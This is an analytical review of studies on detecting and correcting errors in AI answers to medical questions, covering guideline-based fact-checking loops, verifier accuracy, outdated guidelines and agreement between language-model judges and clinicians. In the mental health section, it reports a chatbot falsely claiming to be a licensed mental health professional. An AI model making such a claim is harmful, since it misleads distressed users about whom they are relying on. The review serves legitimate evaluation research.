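| Test (prostate and breast cancer) | 60 | 47% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
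| Tumour board | 40 | 46% | 99% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 100% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

An earlier preprint (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025) reported a recall of 44% on the tumour-board set, with 40% of answers improved. It gave the balanced accuracy for that set as 78% in the text and 91% in a table. Neither figure is possible with a recall of 44%, which limits balanced accuracy to 72% even if specificity is perfect. The published paper gives 72% throughout, but recall and specificity are more informative than balanced accuracy.

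The 78% recall is probably an overestimate. The researchers chose their prompts using the validation set, where adding worked examples raised recall from 44% to 78% but lowered precision from 95% to 61% (66% in the main results). On the three sets not used to choose the prompts, the system missed about half of the false facts.

The paper also reports detection rates for hallucinations alone, excluding other inaccuracies, of 50% on the validation set, 38% on the test set and 25% on the tumour-board set. These rates mean very little because hallucinations made up only 1% to 2% of the 428, 404 and 519 facts in these sets. The percentages correspond to roughly 2 of 4, 3 of 8 and 1 of 4, so detecting one more hallucination in the tumour-board set would have doubled its rate. The 80% in the paper's abstract comes from a different model, Google's MedGemma 27B, on the validation set.

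Four doctors rated the test set without seeing each other's ratings. All four agreed on 85% of the verdicts and split evenly on 4%, but their kappa was only 0.16. Vladika and colleagues are largely right to attribute the low kappa to the rarity of wrong verdicts, but the three figures together also imply that the doctors almost never unanimously rejected a verdict. Most of the missed errors that determine recall on this set must therefore be cases on which the doctors disagreed.

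Across all four sets, the loop improved about 41 of 215 answers and worsened about nine. Half of the improvements were on the tumour-board cases. According to the paper, these cases left more to correct because they are complex and the guidelines have no ready-made answer for them. That is plausible, but a single medically trained scientist rated those cases, supervised by the doctor who had written the prompts. The four doctors, who rated more carefully, found improvements in only 10% of answers.

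#### Is it worth ten times the tokens?

The checking and rewriting use about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer. Self-Refine, an alternative that uses fewer tokens, has a model criticize its own answer and then rewrite it, without splitting it into claims. Vladika and colleagues compared the two methods on AMEGA, a benchmark of 20 patient cases, with GPT-4o scoring the answers against 1,337 criteria.

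| Model | First answer | After fact-checking | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.4 | 26.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0 | 17.6 | 17.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 21.8 | 24.2 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.2 | 24.6 | 21.0 |

Fact-checking helped the smallest model most, which could matter to a hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers. For GPT-4o, Self-Refine was significantly better than fact-checking. But the scores look odd, because the tiny Llama 3.2 3B starts well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers suspect that their prompts suited GPT models better than Gemini. Whatever the reason, a benchmark that produces this ranking is weak evidence about which method gives better medical advice.

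The better argument for the extra cost of fact-checking is that it can link each fact to a guideline passage, which Self-Refine does not do. GPT-4o's first choice of the passage that best matched a fact was correct 75% of the time, and its top three choices included the correct passage 92% of the time. A later section covers the same group's trial of how such links affect doctors' trust.

### The cardiology audit

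*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, published in November 2026 by Ilkin Masimov, Rufana Baghirli and Muhammad Rashid, manually examines every flag from the first round of checking to test whether each one is a hallucination. Most studies of correction loops count every flag as a hallucination.

The study has 160 questions on four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. Half concern the 2025 guideline on heart valves, and the rest cover atrial fibrillation (2024), diseases of the heart muscle (2023) and prevention (2021). Of the 160 questions, 100 describe patients from published case reports. Another model drafted the questions, and a practising internist approved all of them after correcting 40.

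GPT-5.4 answers each question from memory, so that errors occur naturally. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, then splits the answer into claims, compares each with five guideline passages, and labels it "supported", "refuted" or "unverifiable". GPT-5.4 rewrites the refuted claims, for up to three rounds. For questions about patients, the system automatically labels any claim about the individual "unverifiable" and lets it pass, so it would leave the fabricated metformin claim in the answer. Both models are older than OpenAI's GPT-6 series.

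The researchers ran every question three times with each of four ways of searching the guidelines, which produced 1,920 final answers. In the first round of checking, the verifier flagged 606 claims, but many were the same claim in different runs or settings. Counting each only once leaves 160. The audit put them into four classes:

| Class | Flags | Different claims | How it could arise with drug X |
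|---|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | 284 | 59 | The answer gives a limit of 30, and the guideline has 45 |
| Verifier error | 235 | 75 | The answer correctly gives 45, but the verifier misreads the passage |
| Cross-source deviation | 50 | 18 | The claim is correct according to another source, and the guideline doesn't contradict it |
| Version mismatch | 37 | 8 | The limit of 30 comes from another edition of the guideline |

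Only 47% of the flags were true hallucinations, with a range of 44.7% to 50.6% across the four search settings. If researchers counted every flag from this verifier as a hallucination, their total would therefore be about twice the number it had correctly flagged.

The 47% precision probably slightly understates how useful the flags are. A doctor would want to know that a limit comes from an old edition, and counting version mismatches as useful flags raises precision to 53%. The audit may also have missed some real hallucinations. The internist reviewed all 62 claims that the audit had first labelled as true hallucinations and rejected three, but the paper describes no such review for the claims labelled as verifier errors.

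#### A second judge

Masimov and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same prompt and passages as the first verifier and had it judge all 606 flagged claims, along with 300 that the first verifier had accepted. The two verifiers agreed on 74.2% of the 906 claims, with a kappa of 0.505, which is only moderate agreement.

GPT-5.4 had written the 284 true hallucinations itself, but when given the guideline text, it refuted 234 of them. It also refuted 113 of the 235 claims the audit had labelled as verifier errors. Either GPT-5.4 and the verifier made the same mistake 113 times, or some of the audit's labels are wrong. If all 113 were real hallucinations, the verifier's precision would be 66% instead of 47%, so it would help to have a second clinician review them.

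By the audit's labels, flagging a claim only when both models refute it would raise precision to 61% (234 of 383) but would miss 50 of the 284 true hallucinations. The second judge's objections to accepted claims are also useful, as discussed in a later section.

#### Mostly near misses

Of the 59 different hallucinations, 25 were wrong numbers, such as a shifted threshold or dose. Another 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Eight gave the wrong formal grade, and six applied a correct statement to the wrong group of patients. In the remaining six, the answer cited a part of the guideline that doesn't contain the claim.

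Like the errors in the drug X answer, these are easy for doctors to miss but should be easier for software to catch. The paper suggests adding a simple check that compares the numbers and recommendation verbs in a claim with those in the guideline. This would probably help more than a cleverer general prompt, provided the search has found the right line in the guideline.

### Finding the right line

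Guidelines are hard to search because much of their content is in tables and flowcharts. Software that splits the text into pieces of equal length can separate a dose from the column heading needed to interpret it. Masimov and colleagues avoided this by entering the tables by hand and checking them against the original documents, so their results don't include the errors that automatic document reading would add.

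They tested large passages, which keep most tables whole, and small passages, which separate the recommendations but keep each one with its grade. They also tested two settings that searched only some of the small passages: those from the guideline the question was about, or those from the relevant section.

| Search setting | Flags | True hallucinations | Precision | Different hallucinations caught (of 59) |
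|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large passages | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 42 |
| Small passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 42 |
| Small passages, right guideline only | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Small passages, right section only | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 47 |

The researchers conclude that small passages work best when combined with a section filter. The evidence for this is thin because each setting had only about 150 flags. This gives each precision figure a margin of error of at least eight percentage points, which is more than the gap between the best and worst settings.

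The section filter also relied on labels that doctors' questions wouldn't have. Each label identified the section from which the researchers had generated the question. A filter can also exclude the most important line in a guideline. If the guideline lists pancreatitis under contraindications, a search limited to the section on diabetes drugs would miss it.

Lin and Du (2026), in *From PDF to Evidence*, studied the search step separately, using 26 guidelines in English and Chinese and 199 questions. Their software turns every table row into its own passage and attaches the column headings. It treats recommendations, text sections and the steps of flowcharts as separate kinds of passage. They compared this with searching each paragraph or table without its surrounding context, and measured how often the right part of the page was among the top five results:

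| Where the answer is | Without context | With structure |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 51% | 75% |
| Text | 54% | 44% |
| Flowchart | 7% | 13% |

Table rows benefit from their headings. Text did worse because the software bundled several paragraphs together, so it seems best to split tables into rows and keep paragraphs separate. The flowchart result is poor partly because the researchers converted the flowcharts of only one guideline. This is a serious gap for treatment advice because guidelines often use flowcharts to show which treatment comes next.

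One of the failed questions was about how treatment differs between two types of lung cancer. The answer was in two branches of a flowchart, and no single passage covered both. Checking whether drug X suits a particular patient poses the same problem, since the verifier needs both the line with the kidney threshold and the line about pancreatitis. One remedy would be a separate search for each condition in the patient's record. Lin and Du measured only the search, so it is unclear how much their method would improve a verifier's verdicts.

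### Three runs, three sets of flags

In the cardiology audit, a single run flagged 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 hallucinations, depending on the search setting. Pooling the flags from three runs raised this to between 71% and 80%. Of the hallucinations caught under each setting, about 12% were flagged in all three runs and more than half in just one.

These results are close to what chance alone would produce. If every hallucination had a 41.2% chance of being flagged in each run, three independent runs would catch 1 − (1 − 0.412)³, or 80%, of them, which is exactly what the best setting achieved. The same calculation gives 73% for the worst setting, which caught 71%. A hallucination missed in one run was therefore about as likely as any other to be caught in the next.

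Masimov and colleagues recommend running the system three times where recall matters, which would add only a few cents per question. But their paper is unclear about what changed between runs. One passage describes a single first answer per question, and another describes a separate one for each run. If GPT-5.4 wrote a new answer each time, the verifier may have failed to flag some hallucinations in a run because that run's answer didn't contain them. In that case, the single-run figures understate the verifier's recall, and checking one answer three times would help less than the pooled figures suggest. The safest approach for a hospital is to keep the answer fixed and repeat only the verification.

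Verifiers certainly vary somewhat from run to run. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4.1-mini, the cardiology system's verifier, to choose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.9% of its choices differed from its majority choice for the question. Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to make a model's output repeatable, reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that the variation at temperature zero depends heavily on the model. Between identical runs, verdicts changed on 0.13% of items for Anthropic's Haiku and on 5% to 10% for Sonnet 4.5, with much higher rates on close calls. In both studies the models compared answers instead of checking claims, but a slightly wrong threshold is probably a close call for a verifier too.

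Pooling also collects false alarms. Over all runs and settings, 59 of the 160 different flagged claims (37%) were true hallucinations, compared with 47% of individual flags. Precision falls because true hallucinations were flagged 4.8 times on average and verifier errors only 3.1 times, so counting each claim once gives the errors more weight. This also makes repeated flags more reliable. Of the claims flagged in all four search settings, 56% were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged in only one. A checker could show the doctor every flagged claim but list the repeatedly flagged ones first.

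### Errors that correction introduces

The cardiology loop usually ends with no flags left. This happened in 85.2% to 95.1% of cases, depending on the search setting, which sounds reassuring. But the verifier may stop objecting because the model has fixed the claim, because it has made the claim too vague to refute, or because the verifier has overlooked the error this time. The audit followed each flagged claim to the final answer:

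| Result | 59 hallucinated claims | 75 correct claims flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong by the rewrite | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the flag | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged after three rounds | 6 | 8 |
| Different results in different runs or settings | 2 | 5 |

The loop turned about two correct claims into errors for every five hallucinations it fixed. This happens because the prompt requires GPT-5.4 to fix the refuted claims and keep everything else, so when the verifier wrongly rejects "45 or higher", GPT-5.4 has to change a correct number. It might do better if the prompt allowed it to reject flags that the guideline passage does not support.

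Weakening a claim is safer but still makes the advice less useful. "Doctors should consider drug X at a filtration rate of 45 or higher" could become "doctors may consider drug X in some patients with adequate kidney function", which is too vague for a guideline to contradict or a doctor to use. Of the 18 claims that were correct according to another source, 11 were weakened.

Consulting a second judge before rewriting would prevent some of the harmful rewrites. GPT-5.4, as the second judge, would not have raised 20 of the 44 flags (45.5%) that led to them.

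The Munich system had less of this problem because it raised few false flags. Its rewriting falsified none of the correct facts it had wrongly flagged on three of the question sets, and 17% on the tumour-board set. Other models were worse on the validation set. MedGemma 27B detected more false facts than GPT-4o, but it falsified 44% of the correct facts it flagged, and Llama 3 70B falsified half. Each percentage probably represents only a handful of facts, but the results suggest that a model can be good at detecting false facts and still introduce errors when it rewrites.

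*VERGE* (2026) describes a loop that corrects information about bowel cancer symptoms taken from clinical notes. Of 367 claims that entered the loop, 61.6% kept their original label, 21.8% ended with a different one, and 16.1% switched back and forth until the limit of five rounds. The system passes this last group to a person, which seems right, because a label that depends on when the loop stops is not reliable.

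### How many errors remain

Masimov and colleagues report that 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error. Their conclusion that the system reduces hallucinated content roughly tenfold is stronger than their data support.

The tenfold figure compares 284 hallucinated claims at the start with 32 faulty answers at the end, but one answer can contain several faulty claims. Among the claims still flagged in the final answers, 49 were genuine errors. Counting claims at both points, the reduction is from 284 to 49, a little under sixfold. Of those 49 errors, 26 were hallucinations that the loop had failed to fix and 17 came from the correction itself.

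The 1.7% also counts only claims that the verifier was still flagging when the loop ended. It leaves out errors that the verifier accepted, even those the loop had just created. The audit lists 44 flags that led to harmful rewrites but only 17 remaining errors from correction, which suggests that the verifier accepted many of the other harmful rewrites.

To estimate how many errors the verifier had accepted, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict. Five were wrong. Two of these, from different answers, gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. A third raised a recommendation by one grade. The sample deliberately included more claims that the second judge had disputed. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). That is about 452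 errors among all 14,274 accepted claims, with a range from 95 to 963.

This estimate allows further calculations that are not in the paper, assuming that the 14,274 claims are those accepted in the first round and that later rewriting did not change them.

| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the verifier accepted | 95 | 452 | 963 |
| Errors before correction (adding the 284 it caught) | 379 | 736 | 1,247 |
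| First-round recall | 75% | 39% | 23% |
| Errors after correction (adding the 49 still flagged) | 144 | 501 | 1,012 |
| Reduction in errors | 62% | 32% | 19% |

The central estimate is that the system removes about a third of the errors. If no answer contained more than one error, about a quarter of the final answers would still have one, instead of 1.7%. The range is very wide because it depends on five wrong claims and one doctor's judgment, but even the low estimate is far from a tenfold reduction. A recall near 39% is somewhat below the Munich system's recall on new questions and close to the single-run figures, although those cover only errors that some run had flagged.

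On the central estimate, precision was low mainly because errors were rare, at roughly 5% of all claims. The researchers blame the verifier's unreliability, but it wrongly flagged only about 2% of the claims that were not hallucinations. A verifier with the same recall and a specificity of 99% would still raise precision to about two thirds.

### When the guideline has changed

Models learn from text that accumulated over many years, so they have often seen several editions of the same guideline. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses 721 multiple-choice questions in which one option matches the current guideline and another matches an older edition. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time, while GPT-4.1 chose the outdated one 17% of the time. Both models are old now, but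 newer models probably show the same pattern of errors. Accuracy fell gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop at the point where a model's training data ended. The researchers think this is because older guidelines appear more often in the training data. If so, a doctor can't assume that a model knows a guideline just because it was published before the training data ended.

Checking against the current edition should catch such errors, but only if the hospital keeps its references up to date. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a cancer drug. The European Association of Urology removed its recommendations for the drug in 2025, after its American approval for urothelial cancer was withdrawn. A checker that still had the previous edition would label a recommendation for the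 drug as supported and quote a real guideline. In this case, using the checker would be worse than having none, because it would make outdated advice look verified.

A model given the updated guideline may still fail to correct old advice properly. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline changes, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline each time. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, recognized 98.0% of the changes. Its new recommendation was clinically correct in 91.6% of cases but included everything that had changed in only 77.9%. Another language model did most of the grading, but two clinicians who reviewed 300 answers from a smaller model found an even larger gap between recognizing a change and applying it fully.

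That smaller model, Qwen3-4B, kept outdated content most often when the update had changed the strength of a recommendation (10.7%) or the group of patients it covered (about 10%). When the update only added something new, the figure was 3.0%. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% overall, but did not significantly increase the share of complete updates. In a correction loop, the model that rewrites a claim also has to update old advice to match new evidence. Suppose an old edition recommended drug X for all adults with type 2 diabetes, and the new one sets a new threshold and excludes those who have had pancreatitis. The rewrite might adopt the threshold but leave out the exclusion.

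A checker can also test separately whether an answer relies on an outdated edition of a guideline. *SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for breast and prostate cancer guidelines. After checking an answer's facts and page references, the system looks for advice that a newer edition has replaced. It discards the flag unless it can quote the newer passage word for word. This rule is sensible because the system might otherwise rely on its own unreliable memory of which edition came first.

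The researchers tested SentryLine with and without this check, using another language model to grade the answers. These are the results with DeepSeek-R1 as the model that writes the answers:

| Type of question | Fully correct, without the check | Fully correct, with it | Incorrect, without the check | Incorrect, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from the guideline | 69.2% | 59.0% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
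| Reasoning about a case | 72.9% | 78.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Old recommendation against new | 55.6% | 50.9% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| Questions from patients | 52.8% | 61.1% | 26.4% | 5.6% |

The check greatly reduced incorrect answers to patients. On factual questions, it made answers more cautious, with fewer fully correct and fewer wrong. It did not help with questions designed to contrast an outdated recommendation with the current one. The difference on those questions was only a few answers and may be due to chance, but there is little evidence yet that the check solves the problem it was built for.

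SentryLine also recognizes an update only if the new guideline states it explicitly. If a new edition of the drug X guideline changed the limit from 30 to 45 with no note of the change, SentryLine would miss it. A hospital could address this by keeping old editions, labelled by date, and checking each flagged claim against them as well. The checker could then report to the doctor that the limit of 30 was correct until the latest edition, which is more useful than "refuted" alone. This would also separate version mismatches from hallucinations without a manual audit.

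## Where language-model judges and clinicians disagree

Many answers have no guideline or record to check them against, so a whole-answer judge has to rely on a short prompt and what its model learned in training. A clinician reading the same answer also draws on medical knowledge and a sense of what the answer should have included. Studies differ widely on how much this matters. One judge caught 9% of the hallucinations in mental health conversations, while another agreed with physicians on 93% of answers to surgical patients.

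### Medical knowledge

Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *MEDHALU*. They had GPT-3.5 answer 2,077 health questions, telling it to write a plausible but false answer about three quarters of the time. In one false answer, it blamed pneumonia on cold weather and dairy products. Thirty people with degrees in health or medicine and thirty without then judged 500 of the answers. Language models that are now very old did the same task.

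The study scores everyone by F1, which is high only when precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) both are:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The figures below average two F1 scores, one for spotting hallucinated answers and one for recognizing good ones.

| | General health questions | Real questions from the public | Questions about medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Laypeople | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
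| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 with experts' reasons | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The experts did better than the laypeople on every set, and GPT-4's performance was closer to the laypeople's. The experts said they had checked the answers using their own knowledge and sites such as UpToDate and that of Britain's National Health Service. GPT-4 could not look anything up and relied on what it had learned in training. It did best on answers that contradicted themselves, which a reader can detect without medical knowledge.

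For the last row, the researchers added an expert's written reasoning about each answer to GPT-4's prompt. The reason for a verdict usually gives away the verdict, so a gain of only five to seven points is surprisingly small. The study's other figures suggest an explanation. About 75% of the answers were hallucinated, and combining this with the published accuracy and average recall gives these rough estimates for the general health questions:

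| | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 78% | 90% |
| Laypeople | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 47% | 87% |
| GPT-4 with experts' reasons | 99% | 27% |

When given the experts' reasons, GPT-4 apparently flagged almost every answer, including about three quarters of the good ones, so it was far from reasoning like an expert. The paper's figures on the labels are also inconsistent. It reports a kappa of 0.83 between the experts and the intended labels, but the experts' accuracy was only 59% to 81%, and kappa can never be higher than raw agreement.

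Newer models have far more medical knowledge, but they may still misjudge how much a fact matters. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026), GPT-4o and three pharmacists checked 20 statements about medicines and agreed on all of them. GPT-4o then checked its own advice to a hypothetical 23-year-old woman who thought she might be pregnant while taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. It had advised her both to stop the drug immediately and to stop it after a positive test. The pharmacists wanted her to stop immediately and thought the advice understated the importance of folic acid. GPT-4o rated all 13 claims it found as true, and it missed the contradiction even when a separate prompt asked it to look for contradictions. It finished in 42 seconds, while the pharmacists took 18 minutes on average.

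### Judges that have the right answer

If judges lack only knowledge, giving them the correct answer should stop them from approving poor ones. *CLEXEVAL* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on diagnoses. Two models diagnosed 40 rare cases, each in five versions with progressively less information, and a panel of two physicians and two senior interns scored the answers. Four language-model judges then scored 142 answers that the panel had rated 0.25 or lower out of 1. The judges were given the full case, the scoring rubric and the correct diagnosis, and a score of 0.75 or higher counted as approval.

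| Judge | Failed answers scored | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 142 | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model | 138 | 100% |

In one of these cases, the model's reasoning included signs of pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but its final diagnosis was duodenal atresia, a blockage slightly further along. The panel gave the diagnosis 0, and automated judges gave it full marks.

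The judges read the reasoning as well as the final answer, which probably made the task harder. In 69% of GPT-4o-mini's wrong diagnoses, the correct diagnosis appeared in its reasoning, where a judge looking for a match could find it. A judge that received only the final diagnosis might do better. Similarly, an answer in the drug X case could mention the pancreatitis and still recommend the drug.

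This test has important limits. All four judges are small or old. The set contains only failures, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. It also pools low scores from all seven parts of the rubric, so some of the 142 answers may have failed on something other than the diagnosis. Even so, HuatuoGPT approved every failure it scored, which is a reason not to assume that a model trained on medicine will be a stricter judge.

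### What a mental health professional would say

A user asked a chatbot about magnetic stimulation of the brain as a treatment for depression, and the chatbot began its reply by claiming to be a licensed mental health professional. The language-model judge called the reply mostly accurate and scored it 2 on a scale from 1 (no hallucination) to 10 (severe hallucination). The medical content may well have been accurate, but a clinician would regard a false claim to be licensed as serious.

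Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) collected 4,418 chatbot replies about mental health for *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, and 87 of them (2%) contained a hallucination. Three people from different groups, such as clinicians, patients and caregivers, had to agree on each label, and a senior expert settled disagreements. A GPT-4o-mini judge found only 9.3% of the hallucinations.

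The researchers also built their own detector. A language model first scores each reply on 15 features in five areas: logical consistency, invented names or relationships, factual accuracy, hedging, and professional tone. An ordinary classifier, trained on the human labels, then combines these scores with the judge's own. The detector reached an F1 of 0.717 under what they call realistic conditions, with hallucinations as rare as in the full dataset.

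The numbers don't support that description. If 2% of replies are hallucinated, a judge that misses most of them but raises no false alarms is still about 98% accurate. The GPT-4o-mini judge raised none, and its accuracy was 54.6%, which is what a sample with equal numbers of good and hallucinated replies would give. The paper elsewhere mentions a balanced set of 174 replies, so the judge probably caught 8 of 87. Other rows in the same results table can't come from a balanced set:

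| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Fits a balanced sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 54.6% | 100% | 9.3% | 0.17 | Yes |
| SelfCheckGPT | 52.3% | 57.6% | 17.2% | 0.27 | Yes |
| Simple text statistics | 67.2% | 69.1% | 64.4% | 0.66 | Yes |
| Classifier on the 15 features | 75.1% | 76.7% | 67.3% | 0.72 | Roughly |
| RefChecker | 45.1% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 0.28 | No |
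| GPT-5 judge | 93.6% | 14.6% | 15.4% | 0.15 | No |
| o3 judge | 94.3% | 10.7% | 7.6% | 0.09 | No |
| Flagging every reply (calculated) | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.67 | Yes |

RefChecker's recall and precision, for example, imply about 105 false alarms, but there are only 87 good replies. F1 depends heavily on how common hallucinations are, so the F1 scores in the "No" rows are not comparable with the rest. Recall does not depend on how common hallucinations are, and it is low for every judge. RefChecker also needs a reference, which a supportive conversation rarely has.

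An F1 of 0.717 means little on a balanced sample, because flagging every reply would score 0.67, as the last row shows. The text statistics, such as a reply's length and its number of hedging words, score 0.66 without using a language model. The classifier has learned something, since its accuracy is 75% and chance would give 50%, but much of its lead over the judges may come from training on labelled replies rather than from the expert-informed features.

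The classifier's precision and F1 would be much lower on the full dataset. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, it would catch about 59 of the 87 hallucinations and wrongly flag between 740 and 890 good replies, for a precision of about 6% or 7% and an F1 of about 0.12. It can also miss the kind of error it was meant to catch. One reply advised a distressed user to talk to a friend or a mental health professional "(like me)", and the classifier put the probability of a hallucination at 0.0005.

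#### Did the clinicians do better?

Hussain and colleagues blame the judges' failures on patterns that domain experts recognize and language models miss. Their own test of human annotators does not support this:

| Group | Annotators | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed mental health providers | 9 | 0.426 |
| Mental health researchers | 9 | 0.406 |
| Care partners | 4 | 0.556 |
| Patients | 17 | 0.623 |
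| General public | 15 | 0.667 |

These results are too weak to show that patients are better at this than clinicians. The groups are tiny, and they include only those who remained after the researchers removed everyone with an F1 below 0.2 from the original 233 annotators. The answer key also came from agreement between different groups, so a provider who noticed something the others had missed could easily lose points for it. Still, the table contains no evidence that a licence helps with this task, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found a clear advantage for experts on medical facts. Expertise probably matters more for judging whether a statement is true than for judging whether a reply is appropriate.

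The paper also treats its classifier as comparable to a human annotator, because the classifier's 0.717 is above the human average of 0.536. Some annotators scored 0 because they received no hallucinated replies, which suggests that hallucinations were rare in the replies people read. If they were as rare as in the full dataset, even the providers' 0.426 would be far better than the classifier's 0.12.

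### What the answer leaves out

Hussain and colleagues also labelled omissions, and found 124 in 3,368 replies. In their example, a user has thoughts of self-harm, and the chatbot suggests talking to a friend or family member. The advice is reasonable, but it doesn't include a crisis line or suggest seeking professional help. On a balanced sample, a GPT-5 judge detected omissions with an F1 of 0.678, or 0.700 with two worked examples in its prompt. The best classifier scored 0.637. Flagging every reply would score 0.667, so none of these is much use.

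Judges also do badly at detecting omissions from clinical notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the best configurations caught between 24.6% and 36.9% of them.

Clinicians also find omissions hard to detect. The same paper collects published results for human readers, which are only roughly comparable because they come from different tasks. Physicians reviewing texts with planted errors caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, about the same share as for false statements. Clinicians who had the source document found 50.4%. Twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8% (range 42% to 92%) when the missing words left a visible gap in the text. The best judges therefore detect omissions about as well as physicians reading without much help, who miss most of them.

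Software built to look for omissions can do better. *OmitEHR* (2026) compares such a system with a pipeline based on GPT-5-mini. Each system flagged ten possible omissions in every one of 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, and two clinicians decided which ones mattered.

| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| At least one clinician agreed | 141 (56.4%) | 83 (33.2%) |
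| Both clinicians agreed | 71 (28.4%) | 17 (6.8%) |
| Summaries with at least one omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

The two systems did about equally well on their first candidate, but OmitEHR did better further down the list. Of the 141 OmitEHR candidates that at least one clinician thought important, the other clinician rejected half. The importance of a missing detail, unlike the accuracy of a stated threshold, depends on what the reader means to do with the summary.

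### What the reader needs

Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, tried to set up a language-model judge for summaries of patients' records. They had six models summarize the records of 30 patients who were having abdominal CT scans. Eighteen radiologists rated the 180 summaries in groups of three. The radiologists disagreed about what a summary should include. Those who worked with cancer patients wanted the number of treatment cycles and the tumour markers, which a radiologist reading preventive scans would consider clutter. Some wanted a list of the patient's medicines, and others thought it unnecessary.

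Six mid-sized open models then judged the same summaries. Their agreement with the radiologists on whether a summary contained a hallucination was between 0.37 and 0.55 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. If W here compares only two raters, the radiologists' consensus and one judge, it equals (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between their rankings. A W of 0.5 would then mean no correlation, and the range of 0.37 to 0.55 would correspond to correlations between −0.26 and 0.10. On relevance, the best judge reached a W of 0.76, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.5.

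Some raters may also have used the hallucination scale backwards, which would make the figures wrong and lower these raters' measured agreement with the judges. In the study's published key, a score of 1 means that a summary contains invented information. Yet the radiologists' average was highest, at 0.90, for Llama 3.3 70B, whose summaries they also rated best for relevance and structure.

The individual mistakes are more informative:

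- **A missed hallucination.** A summary added that a heavy smoker also abused alcohol, and the judge found nothing missing from the source.
- **A false alarm from lack of knowledge.** A record gave the diagnosis as squamous cell carcinoma of the lung, and the summary called it non-small-cell lung cancer. The judge flagged this as unsupported, but the first is a type of the second.
- **A false alarm from careless reading.** The judge denied that the record contained an X-ray from 4 April 2025, which it did.

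Avoiding the second mistake takes an expert, but a layperson who read the record patiently could have avoided the other two. Some disagreements between judges and clinicians are therefore not about expertise.

### A judge that agreed with physicians

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. The judge checks a Mayo Clinic assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery, for example about fasting, wound care or when to call the clinic. Between March and August 2026, 112 patients had 1,285 exchanges with the assistant. Two physicians classified each exchange independently and discussed disagreements, with a third physician if necessary.

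There were four possible labels, depending on whether the question was within the assistant's remit and whether it had responded properly. The judge chose the same label as the physicians in 93.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.852. Merging the labels into "correct" and "incorrect" gives this table:

| | Physicians: incorrect | Physicians: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: incorrect | 322 | 50 | 372 |
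| Judge: correct | 35 | 878 | 913 |

The judge's recall was 90.2% and its precision 86.6%. Incorrect responses included those that were incomplete or failed to send a patient to emergency care, so the judge was detecting some omissions as well as false statements. In half of the 50 false alarms, it flagged the response as too vague or incomplete, for example because a patient had asked about timing and got only general advice. Some of these patients might also have found the response inadequate.

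According to *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, expert review costs $5 to $10 per answer in recent benchmarks. At that price, reviewing all 1,285 exchanges once would cost about $6,400 to $12,900. Reviewing only the 372 that the judge flagged would cost about $1,900 to $3,700 but would leave 35 bad responses unreviewed.

#### Criteria, task or model?

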